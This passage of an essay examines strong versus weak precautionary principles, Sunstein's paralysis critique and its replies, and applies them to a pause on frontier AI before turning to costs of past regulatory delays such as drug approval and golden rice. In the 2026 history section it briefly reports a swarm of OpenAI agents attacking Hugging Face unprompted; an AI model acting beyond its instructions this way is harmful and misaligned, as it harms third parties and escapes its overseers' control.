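# Strong Precaution, the Costs of Inaction, and How a Pause on AI Development Would End

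## What precautionary principles, pauses and stopping rules are

A precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about an activity that may cause serious harm when scientists do not yet know whether it will. The best-known versions come from environmental policy, where the activity might be using a new pesticide or building a dam. Since 2023, people have made similar arguments about whether the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems should stop making them more powerful until somebody can show that the next ones are safe. Much of the disagreement is about how such a pause would end.

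The cost of inaction is the harm people suffer, or the benefit they lose, because someone delayed an activity or never undertook it. One example is the death of a patient waiting for a drug that regulators later approve. Precautionary rules differ in how well they handle such cases.

### Weak and strong precaution

No single text defines the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, wrote that there are at least twenty definitions and that they are incompatible with one another. He placed them on a continuum from weak versions, which he thought no reasonable person could object to, to strong versions, which would require fundamentally rethinking regulation.

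The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Suppose a ministry suspects that a factory's solvent is poisoning a river, but toxicologists are still years from an answer. Under Principle 15, the ministry cannot justify inaction by citing the unfinished toxicology. It can still decline to act because the damage would be slight and soon reversed, or because the remedy costs too much for what it would achieve.

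The standard strong version came six years later, from a conference in Racine, Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) says that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It was also meant to apply more widely than Rio's version, which binds states "according to their capabilities". Corporations, communities and individual scientists were to adopt it too, in all human endeavours.

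The two texts differ first in how much evidence they require for action. The Rio text requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and even then it only rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay. The Wingspread text treats any threat of harm, whatever its size, as a reason to act. One participant, quoted in *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary hosted by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, summed up the trigger as "reasonable suspicion" that something bad might happen.

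The other difference is who has the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose five years of studies don't settle whether the solvent is safe. Under the weak principle, the factory keeps running unless the ministry makes a case for some affordable restriction, while under the strong one it stays shut because its owners haven't shown that the solvent is safe.

Other groups have written the strong version more bluntly. In *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), the board of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, required an activity's proponents to prove its "harmlessness". It also copied Rio's sentence about scientific certainty almost word for word, but left out "cost-effective".

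On a strict reading of the strong principle, an activity that may cause serious harm should not go ahead until its proponents show that it is safe. The Wingspread participants did not put it so bluntly. They asked for an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". But if proponents carry the burden of proof and cannot meet it, it is hard to see how the activity could go ahead under the principle.

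### Pausing, banning and pacing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the training runs that produce them. A training run is the long computation, on a very large number of specialised chips, that gives a model its abilities. Nearly every proposal to restrict AI development targets these runs, but the proposals differ in what they would do to the runs, and people use the terms for these proposals loosely.

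A pause is a halt to a specified activity that is meant to be temporary. The best-known example is the one proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It followed the reasoning of the strong principle without using the phrase, arguing that companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable.

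A moratorium is a pause that an authority imposes or that the parties agree on. The 2023 letter called for governments to impose one if the companies could not quickly arrange a pause themselves.

A permanent ban has no planned end. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, permanently bans certain kinds of social scoring, meaning the use of AI to rate people on their behaviour and then treat them worse for it. Calls to halt frontier AI are seldom permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence, another Future of Life Institute letter, from autumn 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and strong public support. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, more accurately calls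 this a moratorium.

A pause is open-ended if it has no stated end date and no condition for ending it that could be met in practice. Its supporters may sincerely want it to end, but to someone waiting for the paused activity to resume, it looks much like a ban.

Pacing means slowing the arrival of more capable models without halting development. For example, the law could cap the computing power that a company may use to train a single model, and raise the cap slowly over time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the word more broadly. It covers any control over when AI above a given capability level arrives, and a temporary pause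 is the first option on the list. The narrow sense is more useful, because slowing and stopping have different critics. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wanted the driver to stop the car, first took Amodei to be offering 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading the details.

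### Review points, sunset clauses and stopping rules

Three devices can keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent. A review point is a date or event at which the people in charge must consider whether to continue, change or end the measure. A sunset clause ends the measure on a set date unless someone renews it. A stopping rule specifies in advance what evidence will end the measure.

A course of sleeping tablets can have a review point, a sunset clause and a stopping rule. The review point is a check-up that the doctor books for two weeks after the start. The sunset clause is the prescription's expiry after four weeks unless she renews it. The stopping rule is her agreement with the patient, made at the start, that he will give up the tablets once he has slept through seven nights in a row.

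The default at the deadline is what happens if nobody decides. If a patient misses his check-up, for example, he will keep getting tablets if he has a repeat prescription but run out if he has a single one. For a pause on AI, the default would settle whether the halt lapses or continues when a government or a committee cannot agree. The phrase "stopping rule" can mislead here, because the rule stops the pause, so meeting it lets training start again.

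### From the 2023 letter to the calls for pacing

Pausing AI became widely debated on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. Its staff had written the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) reported more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total has since passed 31,000. No government imposed the moratorium. Looking back, Amodei thought a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control models that could. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence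 drew far more signatures, with over 50,000 at an early count and more than 134,000 since.

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began calling for ways to slow development. In late July 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which they thought the world "currently lacks" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These tools would make it possible to slow down later; the signatories did not ask anyone to change speed now, as the blogger Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did ask for that in September, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own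 successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, but added that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", as Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. Their agreement did not obviously slow anyone down, and in early November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next big training run and proposed principles for federal legislation, but still called a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day Altman and OpenAI's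 president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as confidence in safety grows, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

By the end of 2026, the heads of the two companies most visible in the debate favoured some form of slowdown but rejected stopping. They named each other and rivals abroad as the obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the summer's consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

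### What a halt to frontier training would leave running

A halt to frontier training would leave existing models in use, although the podcast host Rodriguez (2026) remarks that many people picture someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT when they hear "slow down AI". Companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and the public would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as it does today. Businesses could keep finding new uses for these models, and researchers could keep studying them. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that its own proposed pause would affect only the largest training runs, which very few organisations could carry out, and not AI research in general or products already on the market.

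The chips need not stand idle either. Companies use them for training models and also for inference, the computation a finished model runs to answer users. Under the simplest of the AI Futures Project's options, the government would require companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. Companies would keep earning revenue but have no computing power left to train a successor. The project acknowledges that some progress would continue, since engineers would keep making inference cheaper and companies might stockpile training data to use after the pause. Narrower halts allow more work to continue. When Anthropic put off its training run in November, it carried on with smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes.

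A pause gives up whatever the next models would have added to the present ones. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine, which would make that loss smaller in the short run. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if that depends on models nobody has trained yet, a long pause would delay those cures. A pause would also leave today's dangers in place, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face already existed.

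Whether companies or governments should pause frontier AI depends partly on whether the strong precautionary principle defeats itself. Sunstein holds that it leads to logical paralysis because it forbids every available option, including doing nothing. A separate objection is that it leads to practical paralysis, because people apply it only to new activities, so the status quo persists and nobody counts its harms. Two further questions are whether an open-ended pause on frontier AI would carry costs comparable to those of past precautionary delays, and what would end such a pause.

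## Does strong precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein's charge of logical paralysis comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Do not take an option that carries a credible risk of serious harm.
2. Every option carries such a risk, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. Therefore, do not take any option.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep the strong principle has to reject or narrow one of the premises. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a 2003 law review article, Sunstein objected that the principle "leads in no direction at all". He thought the more common complaint, that precaution costs too much, missed something. If guarding against every remote danger would make a country poor, then poverty is a danger too, and a consistently cautious country would have to guard against it.

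The version he attacked requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. But he added a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so one person's unsupported worry would not be enough to trigger regulation.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein gives the most numbers for the case of arsenic in American drinking water. The old federal standard allowed 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Sunstein wrote that, in the worst case, the old standard might cause more than a hundred deaths a year. The lower limit would therefore seem an easy choice for a cautious official.

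But the lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and it might save as few as five people annually. (*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, gives six.) Some researchers think that spending on this scale itself kills people, because expensive regulation makes households poorer and poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cited one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million spent and another of a death for every $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million would cause about 28 or 13 deaths a year, and Sunstein's own worst case was 30.

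The lower limit might also lead people to drink worse water. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more in parts of the West and Midwest, and that the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug wells, and the well water contained more arsenic than the companies' water had.

So people might die under either the old limit or the new one, and a compromise at 20 parts per billion would carry some of each danger. If an official must reject every option with a credible risk of serious harm, she must reject all three.

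Sunstein said that the effect of regulatory spending on deaths was disputed, as were its causes. He did not vouch for the figures and claimed only that reasonable people believe the effect is real. That is enough for his argument, because the principle he was attacking requires action on speculative evidence. An official who must act on a disputed link between low doses of arsenic and cancer has no obvious reason to ignore a disputed link between regulatory costs and early death.

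### Why the principle still seems to give advice

Many governments and campaigners think they can follow the strong principle, which is odd if it forbids everything. Sunstein argued that they can follow it only by overlooking some of the risks, and he used findings from psychology to identify which ones.

One finding is loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In one set of experiments, people who had just been given a coffee mug valued it far more highly than people who had not. Sunstein thought something similar happens with risk. A death from a badly tested drug looks like a loss, while a death that a delayed drug would have prevented looks like a missed gain, so it attracts less attention.

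People also judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people lists of well-known names, people thought a list contained more men when the men on it were more famous. Demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls as memories fade. Sunstein argues that officials and voters take precautions against dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves.

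The explanation that matters most for Sunstein's argument is that people neglect trade-offs. Someone who concentrates on one danger can easily miss the remedy's other effects. Sunstein suggested that experts and the public often disagree about a technology because experts consider both its harms and its benefits, while the public considers only the harms. A belief that nature is benign makes this neglect worse because it leads people to assume that going without a technology is safe.

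Government policy shows some evidence of this selectivity. A comparison by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, which Sunstein cites, found that Europe had been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. Neither was more precautionary overall. Sunstein thought selectivity was unavoidable, because no society can be highly cautious about every risk at once.

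The psychology explains how people might come to use an empty principle, but it does not show that the principle is empty. Some biases are also a reason for precaution, as Sunstein partly conceded. People are often too optimistic and officials too short-sighted, so a rule that makes them attend to distant dangers could correct one bias even while it worsens another. But if he is right about loss aversion, people will tend to overlook the benefits that a precaution prevents.

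### A burden that proponents can meet

The most direct reply to the first premise is *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011). Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, denied that strong precaution requires avoiding every option with a credible risk. He defined it as the view that regulation should be the default when an activity or product poses serious threats, even if scientists do not yet fully understand them. The proponent can then overcome that default by producing evidence.

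The legislature decides what the proponent must prove. A statute might require a company to show that its product poses no substantial risk to health, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that it will meet a set of safety standards. Sachs rejected zero risk as a standard because nobody could meet it.

In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Officials can apply this rule without contradiction because it covers a specific class of activities with identifiable proponents. Congress did not have to prove that the approval system was safe before creating it. Sunstein concludes that strong precaution forbids every option because he applies the principle to everything, including the regulator's own decisions.

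Sachs acknowledged that such rules involve trade-offs. Licensing doctors and nurses, he noted, keeps out the untrained but also limits the supply. About 65 million Americans lived in areas that the government classed as short of health professionals, and serving them adequately would have taken another 16,643 primary care doctors. Some of those people may die because they lack a doctor. All fifty states still require a licence, and Sachs doubted that anyone would call licensing and not licensing equally cautious.

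Legislators can also write exceptions to a restriction to address the risks it creates. Critics of precaution often mention DDT, an insecticide that harms wildlife but kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants bans the production and use of DDT, but makes an exception for countries that register their intention to use it against mosquitoes.

Sachs also accused Sunstein of attacking a caricature. The charge is partly fair. The Wingspread Statement does not specify how much proponents must prove, so the standard could be one they can meet. But the Sierra Club's demand that proponents prove "harmlessness" is close to what Sunstein had in mind, and Sachs's reply does not answer Sunstein's objection to that version.

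His reply also depends on choosing the right activities. Epidemics and earthquakes have no proponent who could carry a burden of proof. Sachs accepted this and wanted to reserve the approach for serious threats that lawsuits, insurance or later regulation would handle badly. A legislature could apply the approach consistently and still do a lot of harm by choosing the wrong activities.

### Versions that do not forbid themselves

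The philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Hopster cites as a defender of the principle's coherence, gave Sunstein a more general answer. In Steel's account, the precautionary principle becomes a usable rule only when someone specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution to take. Different choices give different rules, and only some of those rules are self-defeating.

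Steel then required any precaution to be proportionate. By this he meant that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it, and that among precautions that pass this test, the less costly ones are preferable.

Suppose a rule requires action on any plausible chance of a single death. Applied to arsenic, it both recommends and forbids the limit of 10 parts per billion, because the cost of the limit might also kill somebody. Steel would reject that rule. Suppose instead that the rule requires action only where there is reasonable evidence of fifty or more deaths a year. Arsenic at the old limit might meet that threshold, while up to thirty disputed deaths from lost income would not. An official can follow this second rule. If filters in the worst-affected towns would save as many lives for less money, she should choose the filters.

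An obvious objection is that I may have chosen a threshold of fifty to get the answer I wanted. At twenty, the official would again have no permitted option if she accepted the higher estimate of deaths from spending. Steel's consistency test rules out demanding strong evidence of the precaution's dangers while requiring only a suspicion of the activity's, but it doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

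According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility of harm. Without that restriction, people could always invent a story in which the precaution itself leads to disaster. A rule quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) requires people to phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is "a scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to catastrophe.

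Both of Sunstein's premises depend on how high the threshold is. If it is low, every option probably carries a risk that counts, but few people would accept a duty to avoid all such risks. If it is high, the duty is much more attractive, but some options will carry no risk that counts. Sunstein needs a threshold at which people should accept the duty and every option still violates it. There may be cases that meet both conditions, but the arsenic example shows only that every option violates the duty when the threshold is very low.

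Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, took a narrower approach. He defended a precautionary rule for possible catastrophes, which he called the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle", as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, recount. The rule is maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since a person could hardly leave the house. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limited it to cases that meet these conditions:

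- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure;
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The arsenic case probably fails the second condition, because the money a town spends on removing arsenic could pay for other things that save lives, and residents have reason to care about those. Gardiner's rule then does not apply, and officials have to decide in some other way. This limits the rule's usefulness, but the rule does not forbid every option.

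Sunstein accepted that worst cases sometimes deserve attention, but he objected that maximin is a different principle from precaution, that it directs money towards the dangers scientists understand least, and that research often turns unknown probabilities into known ones. Gardiner can accept the point about research. If a town could learn the true risk from arsenic in two years at little cost, it would be wise to do so.

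In 2006, Martin Peterson raised a separate challenge to precaution as a decision rule. He considered rules that prefer whichever option is less likely to end in a fatal outcome, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad, and proved that any such rule conflicts with a small set of other conditions on rational choice. One of these conditions is that some reduction in the chance of the fatal outcome can always make up for a worsening in the chances of the non-fatal ones.

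If one operation is less likely than another to kill the patient, by one in a billion, but much more likely to leave her blind, Peterson's precautionary rule requires the first operation. Most patients would refuse it, and a rule that let them refuse would have to allow a slightly higher risk of death for the sake of other things they value. Peterson's rule does select an operation, but it selects the worse one. This is an objection to giving fatal outcomes absolute priority. It is a weaker objection to a principle used in one of the other roles that *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* distinguishes, such as a requirement on how people make decisions.

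### Are the risks on both sides equal?

Sunstein's second premise is that every option carries a credible risk of serious harm. This is hard to dispute if it means only that each option carries some such risk. He thought that lost benefits and substitute dangers were "the rule, not the exception". But one option can still be riskier than another.

In the arsenic case, the old limit would at worst lead to more than a hundred deaths a year, and the cost of the new limit would at worst lead to about thirty. The new limit could also cause deaths by leading households to switch to polluted wells, but Sachs doubted that anybody could estimate how many would switch or how polluted their wells would be. An official could still compare these worst cases, and they would give her some reason to favour the new limit. The comparison would not settle the matter, because she would have chosen wrongly if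 the new limit in fact saves only five people and its cost kills thirteen.

The comparison is easier when one danger is documented and the other is speculative. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates from children's toys and baby products. These chemicals soften plastic and can disrupt the development of sex organs. Toy makers might have replaced them with something worse, but Sachs thought Congress was right to give this possibility less weight than the documented danger. He also cited Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who argued that many supposed trade-offs between risks were hypothetical or never appeared in practice.

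Nuclear power is a better case for Sunstein. A reactor can fail catastrophically, but a country that gives up reactors may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. There is good evidence that both dangers are serious, so a stricter standard of evidence would not rule out either. A cautious person has to compare how bad and how likely each danger is.

Sunstein could reply that he had been recommending this all along. He wrote that once people amend the principle to remove the paralysis, it "increasingly resembles an effort to weigh" the health benefits of regulation against its health costs. His later article *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010) makes a similar point about the French constitution, under which authorities are to take provisional and "proportionate" measures against uncertain but grave environmental damage. He thought nobody can tell whether a measure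 is proportionate without some view of the risk and of what the measure costs. He proposed a "prudent" precautionary principle, under which authorities would compare the risks on both sides, balance costs and benefits, and give special attention to irreversible or catastrophic harm.

I think he is right that weighing is still necessary. Steel's threshold requires judging which harms are serious enough to count, and Gardiner's second condition requires judging how much people value the gains they would give up. Sachs acknowledged that a legislature could include a cost-benefit test in a strong precautionary law.

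Strong precaution's burden of proof still matters even if a government and a company both weigh costs and benefits. When the studies are inconclusive, as with the factory's solvent, the outcome depends on which of them had to prove its case.

The alternative to strong precaution can also prevent regulators from acting. Under the American law on toxic chemicals in force when Sachs wrote, the EPA had to show that a restriction was the least burdensome way to deal with a risk. The courts read this as requiring it to analyse the costs and benefits of a series of milder measures as well. In what Sachs called "paralysis by analysis", the agency could not get even asbestos, a known carcinogen, off the market, and it had ordered testing for about 200 of the 84,000 chemicals on its inventory.

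### How practical paralysis survives the replies

Each of these replies avoids logical paralysis by limiting what the principle applies to. Sachs limits it to activities that have a proponent, Steel to harms above a threshold, and Gardiner to a special class of decisions. These limits make the principle possible to follow, but they can also leave some harms uncounted.

Drug approval is the clearest example. The company has to show that its drug is acceptably safe, but nobody has to show that another year of testing is acceptably safe too. If testing takes too long, patients die of a disease the drug would have treated. The approval rule has still worked as written, and it contains no contradiction that would alert anyone to the problem.

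Sachs had two answers. One was that the system can be adjusted from within, and he noted that the FDA has three programmes that shorten the wait for important drugs. The other was that the United States has kept its approval system for decades while developing the most innovative and profitable drug industry in the world. This does show that a strong burden of proof need not bring an industry to a halt. It does not show how many patients died waiting, or which drugs companies never tried to develop, and those are the harms that practical paralysis would hide. (Measuring them takes historical evidence, which is the subject of the next section.)

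How bad the problem gets depends largely on the standard of proof. A company can plan for trials of a known kind and eventually finish them, but it can never finish proving that its product is harmless, because no number of trials rules out every harm. If the law requires that proof, a restriction described as temporary can keep the product off the market for good.

Precaution can also be partial. Sachs pointed out that a default may be a warning label, a restriction on where an activity takes place or a set of protections for workers. Such a default reduces practical paralysis because it allows some of the benefits while evidence is gathered, but it also allows some of the danger.

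### When avoiding harm means doing almost nothing

*The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) makes a related argument in moral philosophy against people who think morality limits what we may do to others, even for the sake of better results overall. They usually hold that harming someone is worse than failing to help someone else by the same amount.

Suppose pressing a button kills one stranger if a coin lands heads and saves another if it lands tails. Someone who thinks harming is worse than not helping should not press it. The chances are equal, but on her view the chance of killing someone counts for more than the chance of saving someone.

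Mogensen and MacAskill argue that ordinary life is full of such buttons. When you drive to the shops, you slightly change the traffic, and so the timing of other people's days. You may change when a couple conceive a child, and so which child they have. That child will affect thousands of other people, and the effects will spread for generations. Some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will live who would have died. The argument then runs as follows:

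1. Reasons against doing harm are weightier than reasons to benefit people.
2. Almost anything you do will indirectly cause many serious harms, as well as many benefits.
3. You have no more reason to expect the benefits to predominate than the harms.
4. Therefore, in the authors' words as quoted in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), "you should therefore try to do as little as possible".

The authors regard this conclusion as absurd. They think the most promising way out is for people to choose different actions, so that the third premise no longer applies. If you work on something that you expect to make the long-run future much better, you have reason to expect the benefits to exceed the harms, perhaps by enough to make up for the extra weight given to harm. They accept that this leads in practice to a very demanding morality, in which people devote much of their effort to benefiting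 future generations.

You could also question whether you cause those distant harms in the sense that matters. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that we might blame an arms trader for a murder but would not blame every supply chain that made it possible. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome that her action made more likely, and the drive to the shops did not make any particular death foreseeably more likely. This seems to me a natural reply for a believer in moral constraints, though she would then need to explain which causes count.

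Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle treats the harms of inaction in the same way as the harms of action, so it forbids inaction too. Mogensen and MacAskill instead criticize a view on which harms we merely allow count for less, so doing almost nothing is the best choice. Their argument resembles paralysis in practice, where the status quo persists because nobody is held accountable for it.

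Defenders of strong precaution often rely on the same moral asymmetry. Sachs, for example, justified the burden of proof partly by the moral obligations of people who want to sell hazardous products. But he can avoid the conclusion that we should do nothing, because his principle applies only when there is some evidence of a serious threat, so it would not cover the unforeseeable consequences of a drive to the shops.

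### Applying the argument to an AI pause

Pausing frontier AI development could lead to catastrophe, and so could continuing it. If companies continue, they might build a system that people cannot control, or one that helps somebody make a weapon capable of killing millions. If they pause, a less careful developer abroad might overtake them and build the dangerous system anyway, or a pandemic might strike that more capable AI could have helped to stop. A rule against every credible risk of catastrophe would forbid both options, as well as a pause half as long.

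None of the replies implies that strong precaution forbids every option. On Sachs's approach, legislators would first ask whether training frontier models should need permission in advance. Several of his criteria suggest that it should. The companies are identifiable proponents, the people at risk have not consented, and no company could pay for the damage in the worst case. Companies would then have to show that a new model met a standard before they trained or released it, much as the 2023 open letter called for them to wait until they were confident about the effects.

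Whether a pause would be reasonable depends on the standard companies must meet to end it. If they could meet it by passing tests that independent experts accept, the pause could end. If nobody knew how to test for the required property, the rule would still be consistent, but the pause would in practice be open-ended. Sick people whom a later model might have helped would have no say in the procedure.

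Steel's test is whether the rule that supports a pause would also forbid it, and the answer depends on the kind of pause. If a single company stops, the danger that a rival overtakes it is very credible. That danger is reduced, though not eliminated, when the main developers stop together and can check on one another. So the second premise of Sunstein's argument may be true of a unilateral pause but false, at a sensible threshold, of a verified international one.

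A high threshold would also help the case for a pause in a way that I think supporters should be careful about. A rule that counts only global catastrophes would exclude the deaths of people who miss a cure, because those deaths, however many, are not a global catastrophe. It would support the pause without contradiction by leaving out one of the main reasons against it. Steel's preference for precautions with fewer downsides gives those deaths some weight again, since it favours pacing over a full halt wherever pacing would give the same protection.

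Gardiner's conditions are harder to meet. The first is plausibly met, since nobody may have reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. But the second requires people to care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and someone with a fatal disease may care about them more than anything. A pause also guarantees little. Existing models would remain in use, and wars and pandemics could still occur, so the worst outcome under a pause might be nearly as bad as the worst without one. Maximin would then give little reason to choose a pause, unless the pause clearly removed the worst outcome.

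The strong principle therefore neither makes an AI pause incoherent nor establishes that one is justified. Deciding whether to pause requires comparing the dangers of proceeding with the dangers of waiting, including the ordinary deaths that a rule about catastrophes leaves out.

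## What precautionary delay has cost in past cases

A regulator deciding on a new product can err by approving something harmful or by delaying something useful. While the evidence is poor, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Another year of tests will catch more of the dangerous products, but it will also delay the useful ones by a year.

When regulators approve something harmful, people can usually identify the victims. If a mother took a certain pill and her child was born with a deformity, a doctor can connect the two. Delay also kills people, but they die of the disease they already had. Nobody can tell which heart patients a delayed drug would have saved, and their families may never learn that the drug existed.

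Officials therefore have a personal reason to prefer delay. Congressional hearings about drugs the FDA had approved were common, but Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating it for failing to approve a drug.

People waiting for a product can sometimes draw attention to the delay. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency created a quicker route to approval for serious diseases. But those protesters had a diagnosis and knew which drugs were in trials, while a child who will go blind in five years from a vitamin deficiency doesn't know that it will happen or which product might prevent it.

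To count the victims of a delay, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the delay. They also have to work out how much of the delay was due to precaution, which is what most of the disputes are about.

### Slow drug approval

The American system owes much of its strictness to thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but the FDA did not approve it in those years. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Reports that the drug damaged adults' nerves had first worried her, and she did not know that it also damaged embryos. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had connected it with babies born with missing or shortened limbs. There were around 10,000 such children worldwide,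 but fewer than twenty known cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples.

Kelsey's refusal is strong precaution at its best, and waiting cost very little, because patients had other sedatives.

Congress reacted in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of that law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted a statistical model to data from before 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the law. The actual number was less than half the prediction, and he concluded that patients had lost more from having fewer new drugs than they had gained by avoiding ineffective ones.

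Other economists questioned how much of the drop the law had caused. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but more so in the United States. This suggests that the law caused part of the decline and that scientists were also running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide is a weak argument for the new requirement, since Kelsey had blocked the drug under the old law, which required only proof of safety.

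A later change in the rules allows a cleaner comparison. In 1992 drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which hired more reviewers and made decisions much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that patients gained up to about 310,000 life-years from getting drugs sooner. Their extreme upper bound for the harm from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000 life-years. By these estimates, faster approval did much more good than harm, although the researchers had converted the gains from dollar estimates and had not counted deaths.

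Much of the delay that the fees removed occurred because the FDA had too few people to read the applications, not because it was taking precautions. Since this waiting protected nobody, an estimate of the harm from "slow approval" mixes at least two kinds of delay: the time companies spend on trials, from which doctors learn whether the drug is safe, and the time applications wait to be read.

### Golden rice

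Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists developed a prototype of golden rice, which also makes beta-carotene in the grain, turning it yellow. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles, so many people expected golden rice to save lives. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it because it is genetically modified.

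*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates the years of healthy life India lost because Golden Rice was delayed. The estimate comes from a model, not from observed deaths. It compares a release in 2002 with one in 2012, using the pessimistic scenario from an earlier forecast of the health benefits. The loss is measured in disability-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year of healthy life lost to death or illness.

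With future years discounted at 3 per cent, a release in 2002 would have saved about 5.6 million of these life-years, and a release in 2012 about 4.1 million. The difference, roughly 1.4 million, is their estimate of the loss. Without discounting, the loss is about 2 million, or 204,000 a year.

Wesseler and Zilberman then calculated how large a cost the Indian government must have expected from golden rice for waiting to seem worthwhile. They assumed that officials expected to learn in about ten years whether their fears were justified, and put the chance that they were at 50%. On those assumptions, the feared cost had to be at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. They took this as a measure of the opponents' power, but the calculation cannot establish that opposition caused the delay, only how strong it must have been if it did.

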